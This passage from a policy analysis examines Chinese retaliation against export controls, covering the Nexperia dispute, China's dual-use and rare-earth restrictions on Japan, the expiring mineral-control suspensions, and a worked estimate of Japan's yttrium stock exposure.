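The Dutch government could suspend its own order, but an Amsterdam court had separately removed Wingtech's control of Nexperia, and the government couldn't offer to reverse that decision in negotiations. In November 2026 the court also told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake. A Dongguan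 court order could obstruct any sale because it bars several Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares or intellectual property.

### Japan's dispute over Taiwan

China's 2026 restrictions on Japan had a different cause from the 2024 warning. On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. *China strengthens export controls of dual-use products to Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry cited her remarks when it banned exports of dual-use goods for Japanese military purposes on 6 January 2026. CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* contrasts this with earlier mineral controls, which Beijing had used mainly in trade disputes with Washington. Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment had been in force for two and a half years when the ban was announced. The episode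 is evidence of how much harm such restrictions can do, but not of how Beijing responds to technology controls.

In February, Beijing banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list. It has since doubled both numbers. The restrictions also apply to companies in other countries that resell Chinese goods to Japan.

Chinese shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 888 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to about 18 tonnes a year later, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026). Japan's total dysprosium imports fell by 82 percent in the first half of the year, to 13 tonnes, according to Japanese trade statistics cited in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). Those statistics show no dysprosium from China in four of the six months, whereas Chinese customs recorded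 none from January to May. Shipping delays or different product categories may explain the mismatch.

Export controls have harmed companies unevenly. In more than two-thirds of nearly 200 stock exchange filings from May and June that mentioned rare earths, companies said the controls were hurting their business or might do so, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. Yet Citizen Watch and the device maker Omron, which both filed such warnings, told Reuters that the controls had little or no effect on their production and earnings. Companies often list risks to protect themselves legally, so a count of warnings overstates the losses.

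Takaichi shook hands with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November but held no talks with him, and the restrictions remain in force, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM’s Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*.

### What expires in January 2027

China has suspended two sets of mineral controls. The suspensions end in January, so the controls would return if Beijing did nothing.

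| Controls | Suspended until | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Wider rare-earth controls announced in October 2025 | 10 January 2027 | The licensing rules of April 2025 for seven rare earths |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, from December 2024 | 27 January 2027 | Ordinary licensing, and a ban on sales to the US military |

Beijing extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls on 9 November (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026) and its suspension of the critical minerals export ban on 24 November, each by only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the new expiry date roughly matches the end of the US–China tariff truce (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Middle powers have no say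 in that truce, but if it collapsed, the October 2025 controls would affect them too, because those controls were not limited to American buyers.

Relations have worsened since. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying that the American rule on rented computing power broke an understanding between Trump and Xi. Washington then announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 percent on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December. Until there is a longer agreement, a government planning a new measure for early 2027 should assume that both sets of controls might return.

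### Why DeepSeek's troubles drew only protests

In February 2025 China's foreign ministry accused governments that had restricted DeepSeek of politicising trade and technology. China is not publicly known to have retaliated beyond such protests. Beijing had several reasons not to go further. DeepSeek's app is free, so the restrictions cost it almost no revenue, and most applied only to government devices. China itself blocks ChatGPT and many other foreign services. Since several countries acted within about two weeks, punishing one would have achieved little.

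China may retaliate against equipment controls because they affect chipmakers the state has spent years building up, and because so few countries supply the machines that pressuring one of them might restore China's supply. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026) reports that in April 2026 China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law.

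Beijing's response to AI laws is harder to predict. DeepSeek filled in an EU form without much trouble, so Beijing has had no reason to respond to it. An order to withdraw all of Alibaba's models from the European market would be more like an equipment control, because it would threaten a national champion's foreign business.

### Estimating exposure: Japan and yttrium

A government can estimate its exposure before it acts by listing the imports its factories can't do without, how many months of stock they hold, who else could supply them, and which companies depend on a plant in China. For a single mineral, the main calculation is simple:

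months until stocks run out = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply still arriving)

Japan's yttrium supply is a good example because both Chinese and Japanese trade statistics are available. Manufacturers use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and inside the chambers of plasma etching machines, so a shortage could also delay production of chipmaking equipment.

1. Chinese customs data show a loss of 870 tonnes over nine months (888 − 18), or about 97 tonnes a month.
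2. Japanese statistics put yttrium imports from all countries at 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026, down 74 percent. That implies about 785 tonnes a year earlier, so monthly imports fell from 131 to 34 tonnes. The loss is again 97 tonnes a month.
3. Subtracting China's share leaves about 32 tonnes a month from other sources in both years. If the two sets of statistics are comparable, Japan had found almost no extra yttrium elsewhere.

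We assume that Japan normally uses 131 tonnes a month, the amount it imported in early 2025, and still receives 34. This may overstate its use, since some buyers were probably stocking up after China introduced licences in April 2025.

| Stock at the start | If use stays the same | If companies cut use by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two months of normal use | 2.7 months | 3.7 months |
| Six months of normal use | 8.1 months | 11.1 months |

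Japan's stockpiling target for rare metals has long been 60 days of consumption, 42 held by the state and 18 by companies, according to Asiatopro's *レアアースの国家備蓄は何日分あるのか* (2026). The government doesn't publish how much it holds. The system also counts all rare earths as one mineral, so meeting the target wouldn't guarantee 60 days of yttrium.

With two months' stock and unchanged use, Japan would have run out of yttrium around the end of March. But in October, officials still expected the remaining stock to last for months, according to World Journal's *日關鍵稀土元素儲備即將耗盡*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Companies must have held much more than the official target or cut their use sharply. An estimate based on the target would have been badly wrong, so a reliable one needs a confidential survey of companies.

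The value of the trade is an even worse guide. The missing 97 tonnes a month are worth less than $1 million at China's domestic price of about $9 a kilogram. Replacing them at the price outside China, $1,150 a kilogram, would cost about $112 million, if that much were for sale.

Japan has few suppliers of rare earths other than China. It has approached the United States, Australia and Vietnam without securing a stable supply. According to Gökce (2026), in *Japan finds high-value rare earths in deep-sea mining project*, Japan will test seabed mining near Minamitori Island for about a month from February 2027, but won't finish assessing whether commercial production is worthwhile until March 2028.

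National averages can hide how much a factory depends on China for a specific input such as dysprosium. China supplied 66 percent of Japan's rare-earth metal imports in 2025, according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions*. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* gives 80 percent for rare earths, probably on a broader definition, but only a third for finished magnets.

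The important plants in China are those that perform a step the company can't do elsewhere, as Nexperia's packaging plant did for many of its chips. Counting factories doesn't identify these plants, so a ministry could ask each large manufacturer which products it would have to stop making if one of its Chinese sites shut for three months.

The last step is to estimate what a shortage would cost the country. If a mineral shortage halved Japanese car production for three months, the direct loss would be about 0.4 percent of a year's GDP (half of car production's 3 percent share, for a quarter of a year), not counting effects on other industries. An economist at Mizuho Research Institute estimates that China's 2010 trade restrictions cost Japan about 0.9 percent of GDP and thinks the current ones could be worse.

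### Stockpiles, allies and the EU's instrument

Earlier disputes show how long a country may have to hold out and who bears the losses. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets run by Lotte, which had given up land for the system. South Korea kept the system, but Lotte left the Chinese supermarket business. China imposed tariffs and bans on Australian barley, wine, coal and lobster from 2020 and didn't lift the last major ones until 2024. It never blocked Australian iron ore, which its steelmakers needed. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under Taiwan's own name in 2021, China pressed other countries' companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, because Lithuania itself sold very little to China.

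Stockpiles are the only defence that works from the first day. They are cheap for minerals such as yttrium. A year's normal yttrium imports, about 1,570 tonnes, would have cost roughly $14 million at China's domestic price, and more than a hundred times as much after the restrictions began. But stockpiles only delay shortages, and a mineral reserve would not have helped carmakers who ran out of Nexperia's chips.

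Joint action has so far produced more plans than supplies. Japan and the United States agreed in October 2025 to coordinate stockpiles, and the G7 countries made a similar plan in June 2026. American and Japanese officials formed a rapid-response group on critical minerals in September. A month later, Japan was still asking the United States to persuade China to release yttrium. The United States has some interest in helping because its defence industry buys Japanese parts that contain yttrium, but its own truce with China left the restrictions on Japan in place.

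The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, is the most formal defence. It applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into changing a policy. The Commission normally has four months to examine a case. Member states then decide by qualified majority whether it counts as coercion, so no single country can veto the finding. If talks fail, the EU can respond with measures such as tariffs, limits on access to public contracts or restrictions on investment.

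The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is slow compared with the disputes it is meant to deter. The crisis over Nexperia's exports began and eased in about two months, half the time the Commission has for its first step. Delays in export licensing are also hard to classify as coercion, because the EU would have to show that China was delaying licences to change a policy. The instrument is better suited to long disputes like Lithuania's, and it may be most useful as a threat. It could also be used against American pressure. The Dutch trade minister has said he will consider countermeasures with the EU if the MATCH Act passes.

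### Has fear of retaliation changed policy?

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, is the best evidence that Chinese retaliation has influenced a government's decision. The Dutch government suspended its order on the company after negotiations with Beijing, while carmakers were short of chips. But it gave up less than it seemed to, because a court's measures still kept Wingtech from running the company.

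The Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act is weaker evidence. The government mentions economic ties with China, but its concerns about sovereignty and ASML's sales would give it reason to resist even without threats from Beijing.

Governments went ahead with other decisions despite the risk of retaliation. The Netherlands tightened its equipment rules in September 2024 and again in April 2025, after China had begun requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. Takaichi has not withdrawn her remarks about Taiwan, even though yttrium is running short. Governments that restricted DeepSeek did so within weeks of its release, which left little time for threats.

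Public records probably omit the cases where fear of retaliation mattered most, because ministries rarely announce that they dropped a proposal after a private warning. The 2024 threat to Japan became known only because people familiar with the talks spoke to Bloomberg.
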